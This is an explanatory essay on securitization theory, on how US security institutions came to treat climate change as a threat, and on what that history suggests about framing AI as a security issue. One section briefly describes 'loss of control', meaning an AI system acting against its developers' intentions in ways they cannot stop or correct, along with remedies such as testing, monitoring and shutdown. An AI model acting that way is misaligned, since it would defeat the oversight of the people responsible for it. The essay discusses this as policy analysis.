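# Climate change as a national security threat, and what it suggests for AI risk

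## What it means to call climate change or AI a security threat

Climate change is the long-term warming of the planet and the accompanying changes in rainfall, sea level and extreme weather. Governments deal with it mainly through energy, environmental and foreign-aid policy. Defence ministries and intelligence agencies also describe it as a danger to national security, and a field of research and policy called climate security has developed around this idea. Some researchers, executives and officials now describe advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in similar terms, hoping that governments will take its dangers more seriously if they are presented as security threats. Critics fear that this language will push states to build AI faster so that they have it before an enemy does. Climate change has been described as a security threat for longer, so its record offers some evidence of the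 benefits and harms of such language.

Both groups argue about national-security framing, which means presenting an issue as a danger to one state that its defence and intelligence institutions should at least partly handle. Most of the terms needed to follow the argument come from a theory of how issues become security issues.

### From planning matter to threat

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside ordinary politics. The idea comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. It starts from the view that calling something a security issue is itself an act, which Wæver compared in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) to making a promise or naming a ship. By calling a development a security problem, a state representative claims a special right to use whatever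 means are needed to block it.

Whether a danger is real is a separate question from whether it is treated as a security threat. Traffic kills far more people each year than terrorism does, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) points out, yet most societies accept road deaths as given, while terrorism has been used to justify mass surveillance and war.

To illustrate the process, suppose a river floods every few years and the government treats this as a planning matter. Engineers calculate how high a dike must be. The finance department asks about the price, householders along the bank object to losing their land, and the council weighs the dike against a new school. The council may also decide to accept the floods. Wesselink, Kok and Warner report in *You Gain some Funding, you Lose some Freedom* that floods in the Dutch province of Limburg came regularly but did much less harm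 than further downstream, and that people on the floodplain adjusted to them without dikes. People in the lower parts of the country had been building dikes since the thirteenth century.

Now suppose a much worse flood, after which the interior minister tells parliament that the country cannot survive another winter like this one. In the theory's terms, the minister is the speaker, or "securitizing actor", and the river is the claimed threat. The state, with its territory and people, is the "referent object", the thing that needs protection. Parliament is the audience, and so in a looser sense is the public. The minister asks for a law that lets the state take riverside land at once, without the usual appeals. These are "extraordinary measures", which ordinary political rules would not allow and which the speaker justifies by claiming that survival is at stake.

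If parliament agrees, flood protection leaves ordinary politics for a time. If the appeals are later restored and the engineers again have to argue with the householders, the issue has returned to ordinary politics, which is called desecuritization. In *The politics of flood insecurity*, Warner studied six planned river projects in five countries and found states moving back and forth in this way, between a "logic of war" and a "logic of peace". He also found that opponents of a project can "speak security" effectively. Villagers who stand to lose their houses to the new dike can say that their own survival is at stake, and so compete with the minister to persuade the same audience.

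The river is an odd threat, though, because it has no intentions. Wæver, following Buzan, made this point about environmental problems in general. Security policy developed around conflicts in which one state tries to force another to give way, whereas environmental damage is mostly unintended. That makes it no less serious, in Wæver's view, but the word "security" still suggests attack and defence, and gives the state a leading role in the response.

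### When the claim succeeds

Until parliament votes, the minister has made only a securitizing move, an attempt to present the issue as a threat to survival. The move becomes a securitization if the relevant audience accepts it. If the audience rejects it, the securitization has failed and, as E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* explains, there has been only a move. The distinction matters for climate change and AI because speeches and reports that declare a threat are easy to find, but they show only that somebody made the move.

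"Success" is a slightly misleading word here because, as Floyd (2016) explains in *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures*, it refers only to the political step, not to whether the measures avert the danger. The minister succeeds in this sense by getting the law, even if the dike fails.

Acceptance is also hard to observe. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the field by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, separates moral support from a formal mandate such as a vote of the legislature. Its example is the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003, which the political scientist Paul Roe had studied. Tony Blair, then prime minister, lacked the public's moral support, but Parliament formally agreed to the invasion. The theory's founding texts offer no clear test of how much acceptance is enough. A change of policy might be a sign of acceptance, but policies change by degrees.

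Scholars also disagree about what counts as extraordinary. In an emergency, liberal democracies seldom suspend the law and usually pass new laws instead. Floyd therefore counts a measure as exceptional if a state passes new laws for the emergency, grants new emergency powers, or uses its existing security apparatus on an issue that apparatus has not dealt with before. By the last test, a defence ministry that begins to plan for climate change has arguably done something exceptional, even though it has broken no rule and few citizens will have noticed. Someone who expects emergency decrees would conclude that little had happened. Floyd would also drop the requirement of an approving audience.

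Officials can also present an issue as a long-term risk, with no emergency or enemy, that society manages through precaution and resilience. This is called riskification. For the river, it might mean stricter building codes and a fund that pays for maintenance every year, whether or not there has been a recent flood. Both framings appear in the American debate on AI. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) analysed twenty-five documents and statements from US government bodies, technical organisations and the press. Some of the government texts identified an adversary and called for urgent action. Others focused on regulation and monitoring, often without a clear adversary, as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly did. So a government that treats AI as a security issue may have either of two rather different policies in mind.

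### A threat to a nation and a threat to humanity

The same climate science can lead to different policies, depending on who or what needs protection. A government that wants to protect its own nation from climate change can raise the sea walls around its naval bases and secure its food imports, and these steps benefit that nation even if other countries do nothing. Protecting humanity requires cuts in emissions, which work only if many states make them.

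Scholars use the word macrosecuritization for a securitization whose referent object is larger than a state, here usually humanity as a whole. It is hard to achieve. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, recall the Copenhagen School's earlier argument that most securitization happens among states and similar groups because they readily cast one another as threats, whereas a speaker who invokes the whole international system has trouble finding an audience. The minister in the flood example knew which parliament to ask, but humanity has no parliament, so a speaker on its behalf has to persuade governments one at a time, and each of them answers to its own citizens.

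In the texts that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined, American technical and scientific organisations tended to describe AI as a possible threat to humanity, while government bodies more often focused on threats to the nation. They think the two descriptions can coexist, but that competition between states can undermine the coordination that a global danger requires. *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), which builds on the work of the political scientist Nathan Sears, makes a sharper objection to *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. It argues that telling the essay's story of national security makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. This is the speech-act idea again, because the warning becomes one of the causes of the danger.

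### What "threat multiplier" claims

The best-known phrase in climate security, "threat multiplier", is more modest than any of this. A threat multiplier worsens existing sources of instability rather than causing conflict by itself. Goodman and Baudu (2023), in *Climate Change as a "Threat Multiplier"*, trace the term to a 2007 report by a board of military advisers that Goodman led at CNA, an American research organisation. CNA called climate change "a threat multiplier for instability in some of the most volatile regions". It reasoned that a changing climate would lower living standards that were already marginal, and that people would then demand more from their governments than those governments could deliver. A drought in a rich country with stored grain costs money, but in a country where armed groups already recruit among poor farmers, the same drought may bring them more recruits.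 Calling the drought a threat multiplier in the second country does not imply that it would have started the fighting alone. Busby (2020), in *It's Time We Think beyond "Threat Multiplier" to Address Climate and Security*, explains that the phrase is shorthand for avoiding the charge of environmental determinism, the belief that climate somehow produces violence on its own. The phrase also does not identify an enemy or imply that any state's survival is in doubt, so it is closer to riskification than to the minister's speech about the river. It gives no quantity either, so nobody can test it until someone specifies which threat grows, in which place, and by how much.

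### Three dangers under one name

The difficulty begins earlier with AI than with climate change, because people who agree that AI is a security threat may be thinking of quite different events. Policy debate conflates at least three of them.

The most familiar security threat from AI is misuse by hostile actors. A criminal gang, terrorist group or foreign intelligence service might use an AI system to write malicious software or get help with a biological weapon. The system works as its user intends, so the enemy is the user. Sensible remedies keep dangerous abilities away from such people and make their targets harder to hit. Developers can screen customers, train systems to refuse certain requests and guard a model's files against theft. Software companies can fix the flaws attackers would exploit. Police and intelligence services know this kind of work well.

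A different worry is that a rival state will obtain better AI and turn it into military, economic or intelligence power. This could happen without any accident or crime, even if the rival had perfect control of its systems. The obvious answers are to move faster or to slow the rival down, through public money for domestic developers, quick adoption by the armed forces, and limits on the export of advanced chips. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of work), counts American visa limits on Chinese AI researchers among the results of successful securitization. It also predicts that people who work with commercial AI every day will be harder to convince, because they can compare an abstract warning with their own experience, and that claims about systems nobody has yet used will meet less resistance.

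Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. This could happen to a law-abiding developer in a friendly country, without anyone hostile being involved. It is not obvious what a defence ministry would deter, or how, even if one calls the system itself the enemy, though a system that pursued its own aims would come closer to Wæver's contest of wills than a river does. Most of the remedies are up to the developer: tests before release, monitoring, reliable ways to shut a system down, and a willingness to wait when the tests go badly. It may even make sense to share safety methods with a rival, because an accident there could do harm well beyond the rival's borders.

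| Danger | Who or what is the enemy | What most needs protection | Typical remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by hostile actors | Criminals, terrorists, hostile agencies | The public and its infrastructure | Limit access to dangerous abilities; strengthen the targets |
| A rival state's advantage | Another government and its developers | The nation's power and independence | Build faster; restrict the rival's supplies |
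| Loss of control of a developer's own system | No hostile person; perhaps the system itself | Potentially humanity | Test, monitor, delay; cooperate on safety, even with rivals |

The categories overlap in practice. Spies could steal a model for a rival state, which could then lose control of it. Some measures, such as guarding a model's files, help against several threats. Others reduce one risk but increase another. A crash programme to compete with a rival may leave less time for tests and so make losing control more likely, while delaying domestic developers to allow more testing may give the rival a lead. Strict secrecy makes theft harder, but it can keep out independent researchers who might have noticed a system behaving strangely. Persuading a minister that "AI is a national-security threat" therefore does not persuade them of any particular policy. Security institutions have long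 experience with hostile agents and rival states, so there is a fair chance they will interpret the warning as being about those.

### What the evidence has to answer

Whether national-security framing is worth its costs depends on three questions of fact.

One question is whether the framing brought access, which here means attention, staff, money, information and a place in decisions, all obtained from security institutions. Access is easier to observe than acceptance because budgets and job titles are recorded. A mention in a strategy document is weak evidence of access because it requires almost nothing of the institution. Even where access increased, the framing may not have been the cause, since an issue already rising up the agenda might have gained the same staff and money under another description.

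Access can be judged by whether it led to action. For climate change, that means lower emissions and better preparation for the damage. For AI, the relevant actions depend on the danger. Someone who fears loss of control would look for stricter tests, or for a release that a government or developer delayed because of such tests. Official language and practice can differ. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the European Union and China, sets out to explain why official language about AI has converged while its governance remains fragmented. Action may also differ from what advocates intended. For example, a defence ministry might spend the climate budget they helped to win on protecting its own bases.

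Calling AI a security threat might strengthen race dynamics, the pressure on competing developers or states to give up caution for speed because each fears that the other will get ahead. Climate change can only partly show whether it would, since no government gains a military lead by warming the planet first. Direct evidence has to come from the behaviour of states and developers that already compete over AI, supplemented by models of competition and the history of earlier dangerous technologies. Any such race should be compared with the one that would have happened without the security framing, because states and companies have commercial and military reasons to hurry whatever advocates of caution call the danger.

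## What securitization theory predicts about gains and costs

Scholars were already arguing about the gains and costs of security language around 1990, when there was little evidence about either. Much of their writing is about how to describe securitization or whether to approve of it, and few of them made explicit forecasts. But their arguments imply different predictions about what happens once a defence ministry takes up climate change or AI, and later evidence can support or contradict those predictions.

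### Priority, and what it costs

The Copenhagen School's main book, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's *Security* (1998), places public issues on a scale. The scale runs from issues that governments leave alone, through politicized issues, on which governments make decisions and spend money, to securitized issues. De Wilde later described securitization as a stronger form of politicization that puts an issue at the top of the political agenda rather than just on it.

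That promotion rests on an argument about survival. Wæver defines a security problem as one that could overturn a state's political order and so change the terms of every other question. A threat to the state comes before the school budget because, if the state falls, nobody will be left to argue about the budget. Wæver cites Buzan's view that national security has enormous power to mobilize a society. In Buzan's account, advocates want the security label because environmental dangers may be very large and may need urgent and unprecedented responses. Successful securitization should therefore sharply increase the attention and resources an issue receives, partly at the expense of competing issues.

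The same argument also implies drawbacks. Treating a danger as urgent leaves little time for debate, and the people who decide what counts as a danger are mostly those already in power. Wæver compares challenging them to playing a game in which the opponent can change the rules at any time. Campaigners who persuade a government to treat emissions as a security matter would lose some control over what the government did next. If Wæver is right, successful securitization should be followed by fewer public hearings, less published information and fewer outsiders involved in decisions. Whoever declares an emergency also risks losing authority if people ignore the call.

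Wæver therefore prefers desecuritization, which he sums up as "less security, more politics!" His main example is Cold War Europe. Communist governments treated dissent and much of their citizens' contact with the West as threats to the state, which gave them a pretext for repression. West German leaders such as Willy Brandt tried to reassure those governments because they thought regimes that felt safer would have less excuse to call ordinary contact a threat. In 1989 the regimes' appeals to order stopped working, even among their own elites. Wæver credits the earlier reassurance with softening the system but does not claim that it caused the collapse.

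The example fits climate change poorly in one respect, because the communist regimes used security to prevent change, whereas climate campaigners hope to use it to force change on reluctant governments. Wæver follows Buzan in leaning towards ordinary politics instead. Governments can treat environmental damage as an economic problem and make producers and consumers account for its costs, for example through a carbon tax. A tax is less dramatic than emergency powers, but it applies directly to the activities that do the damage and can stay in place for decades. E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* objects that the Copenhagen School prefers desecuritization "in the abstract", before looking at particular cases.

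The Copenhagen prediction is hard to test because it applies only to successful securitization. If a government declares a climate threat and nothing changes, a defender of the theory can reply that the attempt to securitize failed. The University of Tübingen's *Securitisation and the Environment* reports that the School's founders took roughly this view in 1998. They thought nobody had securitized the environment at a global level because the attempts had stayed within ordinary politics, though other scholars dispute this. E-International Relations' *A Well-Intentioned Curse* claims nearly the opposite about more recent climate policy, arguing that security language has already made it a matter of exclusive state politics and so has obstructed joint action. To test either claim fairly, a researcher would first have to establish that the relevant audience accepted the threat, for example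 through a vote or a binding order, and only then look for effects on debate.

### Change through routine

The Paris School, a group of scholars around Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans, looks for securitization in the daily work of police officers, border guards, intelligence analysts and the companies that supply them, more than in parliaments. In the school's account, these professionals make something a security issue through watch lists, risk scores, budget lines and training courses. Nobody needs to declare an emergency, and there may be no public audience to accept or reject one.

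For climate change, this might begin with an engineer adding sea-level rise to the checklist for a new naval base, an analyst adding drought to the annual forecast of unstable countries, and a contractor selling software for both tasks. These changes would get little public attention, but after ten years the ministry would have a climate staff with its own procedures. The likely gain is durability, since posts and procedures often outlast the minister who created them. The likely drawback is that the ministry would fit the problem to the tools it already has. A defence ministry is equipped to protect bases and watch for unrest abroad, so it would do those things and leave emissions from power stations to others.

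Some evidence fits this account. McLaren and Corry (2023), in *Our Way of Life is not up for Negotiation!*, describe a "climatization" of security, in which security bodies factor climate change into their planning and draw legitimacy from it. Armed forces make their bases more resilient, and they tend to cut emissions in ways that do not reduce military effectiveness or the arms industry's profits.

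Institutional interest may also explain why the American and European security establishments changed their minds about treating the environment as a security issue. Wæver recalls that in the 1980s they distrusted talk of non-military security, since a longer list of threats implied that the armed forces were getting too much of the money. They embraced the idea after 1989, when the Soviet threat had faded, he thinks to stay relevant and keep security analysts in work. The motive is his inference, but the early spending fits it. Daniel Deudney, an American political scientist, noted in 1991 that Congress had adopted a $200 million proposal from Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate's Armed Services Committee, to use military facilities for environmental monitoring and research, work the armed forces were already equipped to do.

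It would count against the Paris School if a ministry's climate posts disappeared as soon as a new president stopped calling climate change a security threat in strategy documents, because that would suggest that speeches had sustained the ministry's routine work. So would a single declaration that quickly transformed what a ministry did. For AI, the school's reasoning suggests that security agencies would begin with theft and hostile use and would be slower to hire people who can test a system for loss of control.

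### A threat without an enemy

Deudney's objection would apply whether securitization happens through speeches or through office routine. In a 1990 article, which he shortened in 1991 for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he argued that environmental harm and military threats have too little in common for one set of ideas to serve both. He was arguing against writers such as Jessica Tuchman Mathews, who wanted to redefine national security to include the environment. *Reading Old Magazines* (2009), a post from the American defence think tank CNAS, presents Mathews and Deudney as the two sides of that debate. It also traces CNAS's "Natural Security" programme to the literature of those years, so some defence analysts did take up Mathews's side.

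Deudney noted that an invading army comes from another state, while pollution often harms people in the same country as those who cause it, and much of it crosses borders. Environmental damage is also mostly unintentional, as Wæver pointed out too. Citizens delegate defence to a secretive, centralized organisation whose members train to kill and destroy, but they cannot delegate environmental repair in the same way, because it requires changes in how people farm, build houses, treat waste and design factories. Richard Moss, whom Wæver cites, similarly warned that security thinking encourages centralized state responses, which are seldom the most effective way to deal with global environmental problems.

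Deudney understood why environmentalists were attracted to the language of national security. War makes people act urgently and accept great personal sacrifice, and environmentalists wanted a similar response. He doubted that it would last, because people expect a crisis to end. He foresaw a cycle in which public alarm rose and faded, and governments adopted "crash" solutions that were often bad. His example was the American response to the energy crisis of the 1970s, which included a proposed synthetic-fuels programme and complicated price controls. He also expected nationalism to lead people to blame other countries. Americans might worry more about deforestation in Brazil than about reversing centuries of deforestation at home, which would make international agreements harder to reach. He thought wars over resources or pollution were unlikely, but feared that treating the environment as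 a security issue could make them more likely.

Security language might even put voters off. In The Wilson Quarterly's *A Greening of National Security*, the political scientist Marc Levy suggests that a security alarm could draw attention to the costs of acting as well as the danger. He thinks the United States may have responded so well to ozone thinning in the late 1980s because people saw it as a problem of public health and hazardous chemicals.

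Deudney's list of differences is hard to dispute, but it leaves open what follows from them. An army can help after a flood even though the river has no intentions. The energy crisis is a single case, and it concerned fuel supplies more than pollution. COVID-19 is a more serious problem for the view that extraordinary measures need an enemy because, as McLaren and Corry point out, governments imposed emergency measures against the pandemic without one. Deudney's point about time holds up better, since governments presented most of those measures as temporary, while cuts in emissions have to last.

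If Deudney is right, security framing should work worst for loss of control of AI. Misuse and rivalry between states both involve deliberate opponents, but loss of control is more like pollution, which does not.

### When climate policy becomes the threat

Wæver had also warned that security is a defensive idea, used to protect what exists whether or not it deserves protection. McLaren and Corry show that politicians can present climate policy, climate protesters or people who flee a changing climate as the threat, and a way of life as what needs protection. The Copenhagen School calls this societal security, in which the referent object is a group's identity and the state is only its defender. The title of McLaren and Corry's paper echoes the elder President Bush's position at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio that the American way of life was "not up for negotiation".

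Their clearest examples concern protest. In the first three months of 2021, American state legislators proposed more than thirty bills to restrict it, many with direct support from the oil and gas industries. That year Britain's home secretary, Priti Patel, accused environmental protesters of undermining "our way of life and our freedoms". Britain's Public Order Act of 2023 then made it an offence for people to lock themselves to objects or dig tunnels to interfere with key infrastructure, including roads, airports, and oil and gas facilities. After an Australian court jailed a climate activist under new powers in New South Wales, the state's premier said that protesters who put "our way of life at risk" should have the book thrown at them. On migration, McLaren and Corry cite a finding that the world's largest emitters spend on average 2.3 times as much on arming their borders as on climate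 finance.

McLaren and Corry also expect this kind of security to favour measures that promise to deal with climate change later and ask little of anyone now. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine exposed the danger of relying on Russian gas, governments planned gas terminals that would take two or three years to build and nuclear plants that would take ten to fifteen, but they did not ration petrol. McLaren and Corry think solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight while leaving greenhouse gases in the air, could become attractive for the same reason. They present this as a plausible future rather than a firm prediction.

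The quotations leave little doubt that politicians can turn security language against climate action, and that several have done so. Warner found that opponents of river projects did something similar. It is less clear that the language produced the laws. The protests were disruptive, the British measures also followed demonstrations by Black Lives Matter, and rich countries were fortifying their borders before anyone spoke much of climate migrants. McLaren and Corry's cases come from Western countries where politicians used security language, so they cannot show what would have happened without it. McLaren and Corry do not blame the people who first called climate change a security threat for what their opponents later said. But their work gives campaigners reason to expect that others will use the same language. Opponents of AI regulation, for example, can call the regulation itself the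 danger.

### The risk of leaving climate out

These critics mostly weigh the dangers of bringing climate change into security policy. But in *PLAN E*, published in a journal of the US Marine Corps University, Boulton (2022) argues that leaving climate and environmental change out of mainstream security strategy is now riskier than including it.

Boulton draws on the Prussian military theorist Clausewitz, who held that military strategy should serve political aims. Governments have signed the 2015 Paris climate agreement, and many public bodies have declared climate emergencies. If those commitments express what people want, a security strategy that ignores them is aimed at the wrong problem. Boulton calls the danger a "hyperthreat", meaning that it is as destructive as war but so diffuse that people struggle to see the whole of it or say who is responsible. Analysts who search for hostile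 intent will miss it. Deudney argued that security institutions should be kept away from the environment because this intent is absent. Boulton concludes instead that those institutions should change how they think about threats.

Her case is hard to dismiss because a defence strategy ranks dangers and commits money for decades, so a danger it leaves out in effect comes last. Armed forces will also have to respond to climate disasters whether or not they have planned for them, as the Australian navy did when its ships evacuated people from the 2019–20 bushfires. The ordinary politics that Wæver and Deudney preferred has not stopped emissions from rising in the three decades since they wrote, so the risks of using security language may be worth accepting.

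The same record counts against security language. McLaren and Corry observe that earlier attempts to securitize climate change also failed to restrain emissions, and Boulton concedes that calling it an existential threat has not fundamentally changed how the world approaches security. She would reply that nobody has yet tried her proposal, which is for governments to treat climate change as the main threat and plan for other dangers around it. That goes far beyond including a paragraph about threat multipliers in a strategy document.

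Boulton took the critics' fears seriously and looked for evidence on when talk of threats becomes dangerous, including in genocide studies and hate crime research. She concluded that the risk is greatest when people link a threat to the identity of a particular group, and that badly misunderstanding a threat is also dangerous because it leads to the wrong response. Her solution is to direct the strategy at harmful actions and never name a people as the enemy. In principle, this answers Deudney's worry about "us against them" thinking. But the protest cases suggest that the rule would be hard to keep, because politicians who objected to blocked roads soon began calling the protesters themselves extremists.

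Boulton's *PLAN E* uses military planning methods to design a strategy for climate change, so it contains no results. She expects civilian leaders to ask for such a strategy but says she cannot specify how this would happen.

### Terms on which security language might work

The dispute looks different if "security" covers more than one kind of policy. Olaf Corry's 2012 article *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, which predates his work with McLaren, separated the politics of risk from the politics of threat. Gaan restates the distinction, describing threats as direct causes of harm and risks as the conditions that make harm possible. In a wildfire, the flames are the threat, and the risk lies in the dry brush, the houses at the edge of the forest and the badly maintained power lines. Putting out the fire ends the threat, but managing the risk takes continuing work, such as clearing brush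 every year.

Riskification should therefore produce precautions that last through years without a disaster, and it gives officials no obvious reason to shut down debate. But it should also create less urgency. A finance minister can postpone brush clearance for a year more easily than refuse money for an emergency. Chmutina, Fussey and colleagues summarise the practical lesson as focusing on mitigation and governance rather than treating climate change solely as a direct threat. Corry's position would be much less appealing if programmes that began as risk management faded after each disaster as quickly as emergency programmes do.

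Speeches are a poor guide to which kind of policy a government has adopted. *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, another 2012 article, contrasts apocalyptic talk about climate change with the piecemeal, technical measures that usually follow, and attributes the contrast to the talk's mixture of security and risk thinking. A test therefore has to classify the measures as well as the speeches. IBEI's *The Securitisation of Climate Change*, a study of the United States, Germany, Mexico and Turkey, offers a useful scheme that separates security from risk and records whether the thing to be protected is a territory, individual people or the planet.

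Floyd would keep securitization as an option and ask when it is morally justified. Her work is part of a wider debate, which Nyman's *What is the value of security* describes as being about ethics and how far security is a good. Wæver generally presumes against securitization, whereas Floyd judges case by case. She initially proposed three conditions. First, the threat to survival must be real, whatever the audience believes. Second, the thing under threat must deserve protection, which for Floyd means contributing to human well-being. Third, the response must suit the threat, and the speaker must sincerely intend to deal with it. In later work she drew on the ethics of war and added that the expected good should outweigh the expected harm, that the measures should have a reasonable chance of success, and that governments should end them when the threat has passed.

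An island state that may disappear under the sea would easily meet the first condition, but a large inland country would find it harder to show that it does. A claim to unlimited cheap flights would probably not meet the second. A defence ministry that used climate change to enlarge its budget and did nothing about the causes would fail the third. *What's at Stake in Securitising Climate Change* (2013) raises this possibility and suggests that such a use of the climate-security link may not be "just". With AI, the first condition is already in dispute, because experts disagree about whether loss of control threatens human survival at all.

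Floyd also distinguishes securitization that benefits the thing under threat from securitization that mainly benefits the speaker, and researchers can check who benefited. Her conditions are moral criteria, not forecasts, but if they are a useful guide, cases that meet them should protect people more often than cases that do not.

### Evidence that could separate these views

A larger climate budget in a defence ministry would fit nearly all of these positions, so what the ministry bought matters more. If the money went on sea walls around bases while national emissions stayed the same, the Paris School would have the better explanation. If the government also shortened public consultation or classified its climate assessments, that would support the Copenhagen School. How long attention lasts would also help distinguish the positions, because Deudney expected it to fade within a few years,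 whereas the Paris School and Corry give reasons for it to last. Boulton's proposal is the hardest to test, since no state has clearly made climate change the centre of its security strategy. For now, her claim about omission is easier to examine, by comparing states that planned for climate change as a security matter with similar states that did not.

| Position | Predicted gain | Predicted cost | Observation that would count against it |
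|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen School | Top priority and a sharp rise in resources | Less debate; more power for those who define the threat | An audience accepts the threat, and priority rises while debate stays as open as before |
| Wæver's preference for desecuritization | Ordinary politics finds remedies that suit the problem | The issue has to compete with others and may lose | Securitized issues get better results than similar issues left to ordinary politics |
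| Paris School | Lasting staff, procedures and planning | Institutions reshape the issue to fit their existing tools | Climate posts vanish when leaders change their language, or one speech quickly transforms practice |
| Deudney | A short burst of urgency and willingness to sacrifice | Poor crash programmes, blame of foreigners, fading attention | Security framing brings steady emission cuts and easier international agreement |
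| Corry on riskification | Long-term precaution without an enemy or an emergency | Low urgency; easy to postpone | Risk programmes fade after each disaster as fast as emergency programmes |
| Floyd | Protection for those under threat, if her conditions hold | Benefits go to the speaker's institution, if they do not | Cases that meet the conditions still do more harm than ordinary politics |
| McLaren and Corry | Protection for existing ways of life | Repression of protest and migration; delay of emission cuts | Governments use security powers to impose rapid emission cuts at home |
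| Boulton | Security planning and resources directed at the main danger | Threat language may turn against groups unless strategy targets harmful actions only | States that leave climate out of security strategy cut emissions and prepare just as well |

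## How climate change entered and left US security documents

The theories disagree about what happens once defence and intelligence bodies take up climate change. Official US documents show when those bodies took it up, how they described it, and how quickly they dropped it in 2025.

### A Pentagon office and an imagined ice age

According to Time magazine, the federal government first acknowledged climate change as a security threat in August 1991, under George H. W. Bush. Two years later the Clinton administration set up an environmental security office in the Pentagon under Sherri Goodman, who had worked for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Climate change was a small part of the office's work. Despite its name, the office mostly did environmental management. It cleaned up polluted bases, kept the armed forces within environmental law and looked after wildlife on training ranges. It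 also gave American officers a reason to work with foreign ones, including Russians who had to dispose of radioactive waste from old submarines.

A far more alarming document came from the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, a small staff that studied long-term military competition. Its director, Andrew Marshall, commissioned a study from Global Business Network, a consultancy that wrote detailed stories about possible futures to help organisations plan. The study, *An Abrupt Climate Change Scenario and Its Implications for United States National Security* (Schwartz and Randall, 2003), set out to "imagine the unthinkable".

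Schwartz and Randall's scenario depends on the thermohaline circulation, the system of ocean currents that brings warm water into the North Atlantic. It keeps moving because cold, salty water is dense and sinks. Melting ice and heavier rain add fresh water, which makes the surface water less dense, so less of it sinks and the warm current weakens. Global warming could therefore make Europe colder. They based the scenario on a cooling about 8,200 years ago. The circulation begins to collapse in 2010, and within ten years average temperatures fall by up to 6 degrees Fahrenheit in northern Europe and up to 5 degrees in Asia and North America, and there is drought in important farming regions.

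"An Abrupt Climate Change Scenario and Its Implications for United States National Security" describes a future in which hunger leads to war. It relies on the idea of carrying capacity, the number of people that the planet's natural and social systems can support, and on the archaeologist Steven LeBlanc's claim that people who must choose between starving and raiding always raid. In the scenario, refugees from the Caribbean reach the south-eastern United States in 2012. By 2025 the European Union is close to collapse, and China falls into civil war that year. The United States and Australia survive by turning themselves into fortresses. The claim that hunger leads to war is much stronger than the later phrase "threat multiplier", and it is close to the environmental determinism that the phrase was meant to avoid.

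Schwartz and Randall called their scenario plausible but "not the most likely". The scientists they consulted had warned them that it was extreme, both in how much of the world it affected and in the size of the changes. They wanted the Pentagon to treat abrupt climate change as a security concern even though the risk was "quite possibly small". Their seven proposed steps were mostly about foresight and preparation, such as better climate models, measures of which countries were most vulnerable, improved water management and rehearsed responses. They also proposed exploring geoengineering, but not cutting emissions.

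The report went to Marshall, the adviser it was written for, in October 2003 and leaked to *Fortune* magazine the following February, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Clashing Climate Catastrophists*. That article described the report as over the top even by the standards of Pentagon worst-case analysis. The press enjoyed the contrast with the Bush administration, which was playing down climate change. Some of the coverage presented the scenario as a prediction and left out most of its caveats. Knowbodies (2004), a blog that followed the story that week, noted that newspapers were describing a classified document predicting a Siberian climate for Britain, while Pentagon officials and the report's authors insisted that such outcomes were extremely unlikely.

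### Eleven retired officers

In September 2006 CNA, where Goodman was general counsel, convened eleven retired generals and admirals as a Military Advisory Board, with her as its executive director. Gordon Sullivan, a former Army chief of staff, chaired it. Other members had commanded American forces in the Middle East and the Pacific, and one, Richard Truly, had been an astronaut. The board heard from the climate scientist James Hansen, as well as a former aluminium executive, a British Foreign Office adviser and an official of the National Intelligence Council, which writes the intelligence agencies' joint assessments. CNA (2007) published the board's report in April, a day before the UN Security Council first debated climate change.

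The board presented four findings to American policymakers and the public. First, climate change was a serious threat to American national security. Second, it was a threat multiplier in volatile regions, where weakened governments would give extremists an opening. Third, it would add to tensions even in stable regions, through migration and disasters like Hurricane Katrina, which had drawn heavily on troops also needed elsewhere. Fourth, climate change, national security and dependence on foreign oil were connected, so a remedy for one could help with the others.

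Five recommendations followed. The government should write climate change into its security and defence strategies. It should take a stronger role in stabilising the climate, including by setting long-term targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. It should help poorer countries cope with the effects. The Defense Department should make its forces more energy-efficient, and it should assess the danger to its bases over the next thirty to forty years.

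The last two were the most concrete. American forces in Iraq were moving 2.4 million gallons of fuel a day through dangerous territory, guarded by armoured vehicles and attack helicopters, so more efficient engines would put fewer soldiers at risk. Storms had already disabled bases. Hurricane Andrew virtually destroyed Homestead Air Force Base in Florida in 1992, and Hurricane Ivan put the naval air station at Pensacola out of action for almost a year in 2004. A one-metre rise in sea level would flood much of Norfolk, Virginia, the Navy's main hub on the East Coast.

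The board said that avoiding the worst security consequences of climate change required lower global emissions, but that specific solutions were beyond the scope of its study. It had defined national security in terms of events that might involve American forces or affect American strategic interests, so emission cuts appear mainly as a way to spare the United States future trouble abroad. That is a narrower reason than protecting humanity, though both are reasons to cut emissions.

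The stated purpose of using retired officers was to add "a new voice and perspective", and much of what they contributed concerned uncertainty. Opponents of climate policy often argued that the science was not yet settled enough to justify the cost. Sullivan replied that if a commander waits for complete certainty, "something bad is going to happen on the battlefield". He compared climate change with the Cold War, when the United States spent billions to prevent a Soviet missile attack that it thought unlikely. These officers saw a range of scientific estimates as a range of risks to plan for, while a politician might have taken it as a sign of disagreement.

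This argument did not require the officers to agree about the science. Admiral Frank Bowman, who had run the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, described a "raging debate" in which some people saw disaster coming and others saw natural cycles with almost no human cause. He recommended planning anyway, as the Navy plans for reactor accidents, which are very unlikely but would be very serious. The whole board wrote of "moving beyond the arguments of cause and effect". That phrase made it easier for doubters to join in, but it fits poorly with a recommendation to cut emissions, since cuts only help if emissions are the cause.

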